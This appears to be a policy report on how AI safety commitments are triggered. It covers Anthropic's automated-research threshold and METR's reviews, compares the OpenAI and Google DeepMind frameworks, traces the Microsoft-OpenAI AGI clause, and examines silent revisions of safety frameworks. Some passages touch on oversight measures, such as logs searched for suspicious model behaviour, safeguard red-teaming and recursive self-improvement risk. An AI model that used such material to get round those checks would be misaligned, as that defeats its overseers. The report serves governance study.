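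When Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it described the acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. These differ because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish the same experiments. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), yet the company did not think its research had doubled in speed.

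Version 3.1, in April, settled on the rate of progress. It added an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the gain is about 81-fold (9 × 9), rather than the 18-fold that comes from doubling the annual gain.

In July, Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only kept progress at its old pace. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out, so that progress would slow to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restore it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wanted the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and a steady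 pace gives less reason to expect that. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.
2. It observes or expects twice the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase, so that further acceleration seems likely.

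The second route is much more exact than "dramatic acceleration", and each revision removed an ambiguity. But no revision could make the rate of progress easy to measure.

### A close call in August

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that it was plausible the overall figure exceeded two.

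METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's February report had rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, but METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating.

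METR reviewed the August report as part of a wider investigation. The investigation took 11 weeks between August and October and drew on internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

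The choice of models also affected the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. A rule about which models to cover can therefore determine whether anyone notices an acceleration.

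With a range of 1.1 to 2.9, whether the trigger is met depends mostly on how much certainty it requires. This evidence is more than enough if the duty begins as soon as the developer cannot rule out a doubling, but it falls well short if the developer must be confident of one. Version 2.0 of the RSP placed the burden on Anthropic to show that a model was far from the threshold. Under version 3.4, the company considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, but the policy does not specify how sure the company must be. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

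### The November determination

The answer came in an unusual place. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files before offering shares to the American public, went to the regulator on 26 October. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared it with two later amendments:

- In the original, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
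- On 2 November it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it stated that it had determined that the threshold was met. The basis was what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 one day before the last amendment. In it, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR had tested an early version of the model. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but described this view as uncertain.

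Zinner points out that both documents can be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the whole company. Mowshowitz (2026) was more critical in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, where he thought the system card should have declared the threshold met, given that METR had published its estimate only days earlier.

Much of the confusion arises because the trigger combines two routes to the threshold that need different tests. The first route concerns what models can do, so it makes sense to test each new model against it. The second concerns the speed of a whole research programme, so no single model can meet it. Anthropic nevertheless reported on both routes model by model. A drafter who wants to cover both should write two triggers, one tested against each new model and the other checked in a quarterly review of the company's pace.

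The words "observe or expect" also mattered. Benchmark results show faster progress only after the research that caused it is finished. A trigger that counts expectations lets a company act sooner, but outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

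In this case the company declared a threshold met based on what it expected, which is less worrying than using a forecast to delay. A developer with the same discretion could forecast a slowdown and put off its duties. A trigger based on forecasts should therefore require the developer to record each forecast, show it to an outside reviewer and later publish how accurate it was.

### What the determination changed

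Few new duties clearly followed. For this threshold, the RSP lists several things that Anthropic plans to do:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" research into protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by people or by models
- run systematic assessments of whether its models behave as intended
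- make its own testers better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes
- report on all of this and have at least one independent expert review it.

These measures would be useful, but Anthropic was already pursuing most of them. A footnote in the policy describes the list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, and the goals in the company's safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". In May 2026 Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its moonshot projects from 15 May to 30 September so that it could spend the resources on broader security improvements. That may have been the right choice, but it shows that the date did not bind the company.

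The policy also sets out stronger measures for the whole industry, including security that could probably withstand well-resourced attackers and a strong argument that no employee could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these on its own.

Anthropic has a firmer duty to obtain a full external review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. But the November determination rested on expected progress, not on any current model, so the company could argue that it has no highly capable model yet and that the duty has not begun. The opposite reading is also possible because the policy says the threshold reflects its definition of highly capable models. A drafter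 can avoid this ambiguity by using the same words for the triggering event and for the condition on the duty.

Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish more. It would have had less to evaluate if the consequences had been settled beforehand.

Before the determination, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. Anthropic did reword this threshold in July, a week before the date the August assessment applied to, but in November it declared the threshold met, so the prediction was wrong on that point. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic acted on the event, because the policy required so little.

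### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the same danger

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the other two leading developers, have written their own triggers for automated research. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the table shows the Critical one. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Framework | Trigger based on speed | Trigger based on ability |
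| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the baseline rate of progress, observed or expected | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A research agent that outperforms human scientists |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has already made progress substantially faster than historical rates | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

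Anthropic's speed trigger would normally apply first of the three, because it requires only a doubling in the pace of progress, and an expected doubling counts. OpenAI's requires progress to be five times as fast and to stay that way for months. By then, a developer could have produced several generations of models under the old safeguards. OpenAI's High level applies earlier, when a model is as useful to each researcher as a skilled mid-career engineering assistant would have been in 2024. Google DeepMind's wording gives no figure, so the company and its critics could disagree for a long time about what "substantially" means.

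Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, intended to give warning before a model reaches that level. The others lack this in the same form. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company responded with further testing. The alert threshold is useful because it builds the safety margin into the framework instead of leaving it to the testers.

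OpenAI specifies the clearest consequences. It must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

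When OpenAI published the framework, it had not decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it promised to halt further development of such a model until it had. This is a good way to handle a consequence that nobody can specify yet, because a developer that faces a halt has a strong reason to work out the safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" gives the developer a reason to wait.

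### Compute, dates and incidents

Some triggers avoid judgements about capability. One common choice is the amount of computing used to train a model. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for legislation would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure against the developer's records. But the figure is a poor measure of what the model can do. Dangerous models may need less computing as methods improve, and Anthropic acknowledged that the law might eventually need a capability threshold as well. Distillation makes the measure even less reliable, because a small model can learn from a large one using much less computing. Compute therefore works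 better for deciding who has to test than for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

Dates are the easiest trigger to verify. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months whether or not anyone thinks risk has changed, so nobody can avoid the duty by taking an optimistic view. But six months is a long time if capability doubles every four months, and in quiet periods the reports will contain little new information.

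An incident, such as a theft of model weights, is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm and works as a trigger only if someone notices it. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. In August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have helped during those months, but a duty to test the classifiers every month might have.

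These triggers work best together. Compute can determine which developers must test, a date can set the longest gap between tests, the test results can determine the safeguards, and an incident can trigger a new test immediately.

The hospital group usually doesn't need a capability trigger. If it worries that a future model will be able to change prescriptions in the records system, its contract can make the duty begin when the vendor requests write access to that system. Both sides can prove that the request was made, and the group doesn't have to measure the model's ability.

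### A sample trigger

A developer could replace its vague promise about hacking with this:

1. This commitment covers every model that the Developer releases or that its staff use outside the testing team. A distilled, fine-tuned or compressed version counts as a new model unless a short test shows that it is no more capable and that its safeguards still work.
2. The capability is breaking into a defended company network without human help. A model's score is the longest break-in that it completes in at least half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled human would need.
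3. The Developer will test each model before staff first use it, and every three months afterwards with the latest tools. The trigger is met at a score of 10 hours, or if the tests can no longer show that the score is below 10 hours.
4. The safety officer will decide within 14 days of each test whether the trigger is met. An outside evaluator with access to the same evidence may also declare it met.
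5. Once the trigger is met, only named staff may use the model until the safeguards in the Schedule are in place. If they are not in place within 60 days of the test, the Developer will stop running the model until they are.
6. The Developer will recalculate the 10-hour figure every three months from the latest rate of progress and publish the calculation.

The 10-hour figure comes from the earlier example. With a danger level of 40 hours, tests every three months and two months to install safeguards, the required margin is 3.6, which the sample rounds up to 4. If capability began to double every two months, the margin would rise to about 8.5 and the figure would have to be below 5 hours. Without paragraph 6, the trigger would then come too late even if the developer followed every other paragraph.

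A model that tests at exactly 10 hours might be more than five months away from the danger level, and for part of that time the early safeguards would inconvenience users for little benefit. The danger level of 40 hours is also only an expert judgement. It may be far too high for a poorly defended hospital and too low for a bank.

Developers will probably resist paragraph 4 most, because it lets an outsider impose an expensive duty. A weaker version would require the developer to publish the evaluator's opinion next to its own. In August 2026, this requirement would have put METR's "roughly two" next to Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", nearly three months before METR published its review.

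## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known capability trigger in a commercial contract was the artificial general intelligence (AGI) clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, which lasted from 2019 to April 2026. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI, roughly a system that can do most work better than people. The companies changed the clause twice and then dropped it, and OpenAI never formally invoked it.

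### The original bargain

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI needed money for computing power. OpenAI said at the time that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It chose instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal excluded AGI so that technology that might change the world would not end up with a single profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

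The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system, which would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

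An outsider would struggle to apply that definition. Suppose a system outperforms people in jobs that make up 40 per cent of working hours but 55 per cent of wages. It is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to hours. Reuters also asked, in *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, whether anyone could measure this before businesses adopted the system, a step that legal or ethical concerns might delay.

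Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some Microsoft executives had doubts about the clause but agreed to it because the company was behind in AI. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, wrote that Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing later ones. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, the clause was much weaker than its reputation suggested.

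### A threshold measured in profit

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies reportedly added a second definition, "Sufficient AGI". They did not publish this agreement, so its terms are known only from press reports. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach the threshold when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder put Microsoft's share at $92 billion at the time. The board only had to determine that the systems could earn this much, but Microsoft had to approve the board's method.

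An accountant can check profits that a company has already made, but profits that a system could make have to be forecast, so a profit test may be no easier to verify than "most economically valuable work". If OpenAI expected a new model to earn $10 billion a year for ten years, Microsoft could reply that competitors would catch up within two, and both forecasts might be honest. Microsoft's right to approve the method protected it from an inflated forecast, but also let it delay a finding by rejecting one method after another.

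The profit test also had little to do with the clause's original purpose. It depended on how well a system sold rather than how dangerous it was, so a dangerous system with few customers could fail it.

By 2025 Altman was suggesting that AGI was close, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such claims as benchmark hacking and proposed a different test, growth of 10 per cent a year in the world economy. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer. Microsoft could have objected that programming is only a small part of economically valuable work, but it would have had to sue for bad faith, and Windows Central noted that the case could take a very long time.

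OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm before selling shares to the public, but it needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft withheld that approval while it pressed for the clause's removal. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have moved the threshold further into the future without making it easier to recognise.

### The expert panel

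On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. The agreement also tied some of Microsoft's rights to dates, as the companies' announcements of this deal and the one that replaced it show:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
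| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's API through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The research methods in the second row did not include model weights or architecture, which Microsoft could keep using after AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with others, which its contract had reportedly barred until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within a limit on computing power. The companies were therefore able to agree on a measurable limit, which OpenAI (2025) described as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

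The panel took the final decision away from a board with a strong interest in the answer. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the companies had not explained publicly how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The commentator Siegler asked who was on it, and doubted that experts could settle a definition when no one else had. Independent experts can judge what a system does more fairly than either company, but they cannot tell from its performance whether the parties meant hours or wages.

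The panel also had no role until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Yet in February 2026 the companies jointly stated that their revenue-share and licence terms, the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were all unchanged. A contract that depends on a declaration should specify what counts as one, such as a written notice that the board has approved.

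### How much turned on the panel's answer

OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue. If OpenAI earned $60 billion a year, that share would be $12 billion, or $1 billion a month. Under the October terms, the share continued until the panel verified AGI, so each month the panel spent reviewing a valid declaration would have brought Microsoft another $1 billion. OpenAI had an equally large reason to declare early. A panel with no deadline would have faced great pressure from both sides.

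The total at stake was larger. The Information reported in 2026 that the April agreement capped the payments at $38 billion, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Together these figures imply uncapped payments of about $135 billion. A verified declaration would have ended the share on all later revenue. The estimate depends on forecasts of OpenAI's growth, but even a fraction of that sum would have justified a long lawsuit.

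The four versions of the agreement compare as follows:

| Version | Could an outsider verify the event? | Who gained from the finding? | What turned on it? | What happened during a dispute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019: the board decides | Hardly, since "most" work had no agreed measure | OpenAI by declaring AGI, Microsoft by denying it | Access to AGI and possibly to all later technology | Uncertain; probably a lawsuit |
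| 2023: ability to earn about $100 billion | Only with an agreed method of forecasting | The same, but Microsoft could reject a method | Microsoft's exclusive rights | Apparently no finding until Microsoft approved a method |
| October 2025: a panel verifies | The panel could rule, but the public definition was vague | The same | A 20 per cent revenue share, exclusivity and research access | The revenue share continued |
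| April 2026: dates and a cap | Yes | Neither company | None of the announced terms | Payments continue |

The October announcement tied the end of the revenue share to the panel's verification of AGI, but it said only that exclusivity lasted "until" AGI. Unless the contract was more precise, OpenAI could have claimed the right to sell through other clouds from the day it declared AGI, while Microsoft could have insisted on waiting for the panel.

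### Why dates and a cap replaced the trigger

The companies dropped the AGI terms in an amendment of 27 April 2026, two months after confirming that the terms were unchanged. Under the amendment, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to the cap. Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share, reportedly 20 per cent, of its own revenue from OpenAI's models.

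OpenAI gave up the chance that its payments would end early in exchange for a cap on their total. At a rate of 20 per cent, it reaches the $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion in revenue, which PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) expects around 2028. Investors can price a debt of known maximum size much more easily than one that ends when a panel recognises AGI, which mattered to OpenAI because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that before the October agreement OpenAI had told some shareholders the percentage would fall considerably. The percentage stayed the same, and the cap reduced the expected total instead.

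Microsoft gave up exclusivity and any payments above the cap. An AGI declaration could no longer cut off its income from OpenAI, and because Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of the company, it would still benefit if OpenAI did unexpectedly well.

A supplier's partners also find a trigger less attractive when the supplier expects to meet it soon. In February 2026, GeekWire quoted Altman as telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". A cloud company about to spend billions on data centres for OpenAI wants a contract that covers the life of those data centres.

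Even with dates and caps, the companies may disagree about which income counts as revenue, for example when OpenAI sells a product jointly with another firm. But accountants routinely settle such questions, and each one usually affects only part of the payments.

### What the public lost

The original clause would have denied Microsoft access to AGI because OpenAI thought such a powerful technology should benefit everyone. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 however capable the models become. The October agreement extended the licence to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI (2026) did not mention these guardrails when it announced the April amendment, although the contract may still include them.

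OpenAI has other safeguards. A nonprofit foundation oversees the company, which is now a public benefit corporation. This type of business must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The duty to pursue this mission governs how OpenAI behaves but does not give it a right to withhold a model it has already licensed to Microsoft.

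The loss is easy to overstate, because the clause restricted only one partner and did not stop OpenAI from selling AGI. It also relied on OpenAI's board to act against the company's largest investor. *Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, describes the broad discretion of AI companies' boards as a counterweight to the pressure for profit. It also cautions that these arrangements are imperfect, and mentions Microsoft's power as both investor and supplier in the turmoil at OpenAI.

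The more basic weakness was that the public was not a party to the contract, so Microsoft and OpenAI could agree to remove the clause without the consent of others who might have benefited from it. A company that wants a limit to survive renegotiation should also put it somewhere its partner cannot help to change, such as the company's charter, and require an outside body's consent for any amendment.

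### Did the clause work by forcing the companies to renegotiate?

The clause may have been useful even though no one invoked it, because the threat of a bad outcome pushed the companies to renegotiate while both still had something to offer. In 2019 they couldn't have written sensible terms for technology that did not exist. A vague but alarming clause meant that neither could ignore the subject as models improved, and they replaced it before any declaration led to a lawsuit.

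The 2025 talks partly support this. The clause was one of the main obstacles, Microsoft wanted it removed, and OpenAI gave up its board's power to decide alone whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft also got a licence that would survive AGI, which suggests that it took the threat seriously even though Nadella doubted that AGI was near.

But other events prompted both sets of talks, which would probably have happened without an AGI clause. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure. In 2026 the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract, according to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) adds that Microsoft hinted at a dispute over the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

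The clause therefore seems to have affected the terms of the new agreements more than their timing. Nobody can say by how much, because each agreement also settled exclusivity, cloud spending or Microsoft's stake. If OpenAI had not needed Microsoft's approval in 2025, it might well have declared AGI before renegotiating. Parties who want a clause to start talks should specify a date or event that triggers them, instead of relying on fear of what happens without talks.

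### What the parties could have written instead

The companies could have set up the panel in 2019, when "everyone laughed at" the clause, according to The Decoder, and agreement would have been easy to reach. Each company might name one expert, and those two could choose a third. The panel would see OpenAI's test results and have 60 days to decide. Meanwhile, the disputed payments would go into an account held by a third party, and the winner would receive them with interest. Microsoft would then gain much less from delay. The hospital group and its vendor could do the same on a small scale by naming an outside physician in advance to settle disputes about serious errors.

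Graded steps would have made each finding matter less. For example, Microsoft's licence could become non-exclusive when OpenAI's systems matched skilled workers on half of a fixed sample of paid tasks. Microsoft could lose access to new research methods at three quarters, and new models would fall outside its licence only at nine tenths. A mistaken finding at the first step would do limited harm. But the companies would have three occasions to argue instead of one, and somebody would have to replace tasks in the sample as they went out of date.

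Payments that taper by date would also have lowered the stakes of a finding of AGI. Suppose OpenAI earns $60 billion a year and the share it pays Microsoft falls from 20 per cent in 2026 to 16, 12, 8 and finally 4 per cent in 2030. A finding at the start of 2029 that ended the payments would save OpenAI $7.2 billion, compared with $24 billion if the share had stayed at 20 per cent.

Other industries have moved from vague triggers to events that are easy to observe. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, through which investors take on the risk of a disaster in exchange for regular payments. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Many such bonds now depend on measurements such as the wind speed at a given place. These measurements can miss serious harm, such as a slow storm flooding a city, but both sides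 know whether the threshold has been reached. When drug companies merge, a later payment often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. That works because a regulator makes the decision for its own reasons, whereas no regulator certifies AGI.

Amazon's 2026 agreement to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI uses one trigger of this kind. Amazon must buy the last $35 billion of shares if OpenAI notifies it of a filing to go public, and the obligation expires at the end of 2028. A second milestone can also force the purchase, but the companies removed its definition from the published contract. Earlier press reports suggested this milestone might be AGI. Altman's remark about deals that "stop" at AGI does not rule this out, because reaching the milestone would start a payment.

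Microsoft and OpenAI could also have made payments follow the dates and the cap whatever the panel found, while still excluding from Microsoft's licence any model the panel judged to be AGI. OpenAI would then have less to gain from a false declaration, but it might still want to keep a strong model from a competitor. To remove that temptation, the contract could bar OpenAI from selling any model it withheld from Microsoft as AGI. OpenAI's board would then declare AGI only if it was prepared to give up those sales, as it might be if it thought the model too dangerous for any company to sell.

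## Rules for changing a published safety framework

A developer can rewrite its safety framework without asking anyone outside the company, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI both had to agree before they could drop the AGI clause. This makes the framework's update clause very important. It sets out who may change a commitment, how they may change it, what notice they must give, and what record they must keep.

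### What the clause has to settle

Anthropic has revised its framework, the RSP, more often than any other developer has revised its own. The table compares the amendment rule in version 3.4 with the questions an update clause should answer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

| Question | Anthropic's rule | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
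| Who proposes a change? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the trust or an outsider can propose one |
| Who approves it? | The board, in consultation with the trust | What happens if the trust objects |
| How much notice does the public get? | None required | Whether outsiders can comment first |
| When does a change take effect? | On a stated date, with the new text public by then | How long staff have to prepare |
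| What record does the company keep? | The current version online and a log of differences | How detailed the log must be |
| Which text governs a model already in testing? | No rule | Whether the company can loosen a test midway |
| Is weakening harder than strengthening? | No | |

Board approval is the most useful part of Anthropic's process for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, because a team with a launch date cannot loosen the policy by itself. But Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot veto changes. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It could give the trust the same kind of power over changes to the policy.

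The missing rule on models in testing matters because a developer has the most to gain from a change when a model is about to fail. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get round its safeguards. Later that month it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The reasoning may be sound, but outsiders will find it hard to trust a change made so close to the decision it affects.

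The July 2026 rewording of the automated research threshold also came shortly before an assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, so readers can at least see that the wording changed. An update clause could require the developer to use both the old and the new text when assessing any model already in testing.

### Nine versions of one policy

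Anthropic published version 1.0 of its safety framework in September 2023 and revised it three times in the next 20 months. It then published five versions in 134 days, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in July. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version.

Some of these changes clarify a rule by choosing between two readings of it, and others correct a rule that missed its purpose. Others strengthen or weaken what the company has to do. Sorted this way, the main changes are:

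| Version | Clarifying or correcting | Strengthening | Weakening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards, not a type of model | New research threshold; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; early signs that a model can copy itself and survive unaided lead to more tests instead of stronger safeguards |
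| 2.1, March 2025 | Research threshold split into two levels | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | | Sophisticated insiders excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0, February 2026 | | Regular Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals | Unilateral pause dropped |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold defined more exactly; company free to pause in any circumstances | | |
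| 3.2, April 2026 | | More powers and regular briefings for the trust | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons | | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold reworded; several outside reviewers may share one report | Company must disclose that it has made a redaction | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

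The first column gives a reason for a change and the other two give its effect, so one change can belong in two columns. On its website, Anthropic described the two updates in version 3.1 as minor and wrote that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. But in the policy's own changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. An outside researcher who traced the same revision found that it weakened four commitments and added one.

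Version 3.3 is even harder to classify. Anthropic said it revised the weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", but a reader cannot tell from this reason whether more or fewer models would now meet the threshold. A useful record would state the reason for a change and its direction separately.

Most changes are much less obvious than the largest one, which is easy to see without a record. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 opens by calling it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

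### How many changes developers announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much a reader can learn about a revision from the developer's account of it. It covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, seven of which had issued at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones.

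A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly they must act, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. The answer took one of three forms:

- Announced. Until April 2026 Meta promised not to release a model whose risk it rated high. Its changelog states that the measure went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
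- Partly announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" without giving the direction.
- Silent. In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the difference.

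Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and these contained 392 material changes. Zhu reports two rates. The strict one treats a partly announced change as unidentified, and the lenient one does not:

strict rate = (134 partly announced + 118 silent) ÷ 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 silent ÷ 392 = 30%

Both rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient one to 43 per cent. The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient one to 20 per cent.

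| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |
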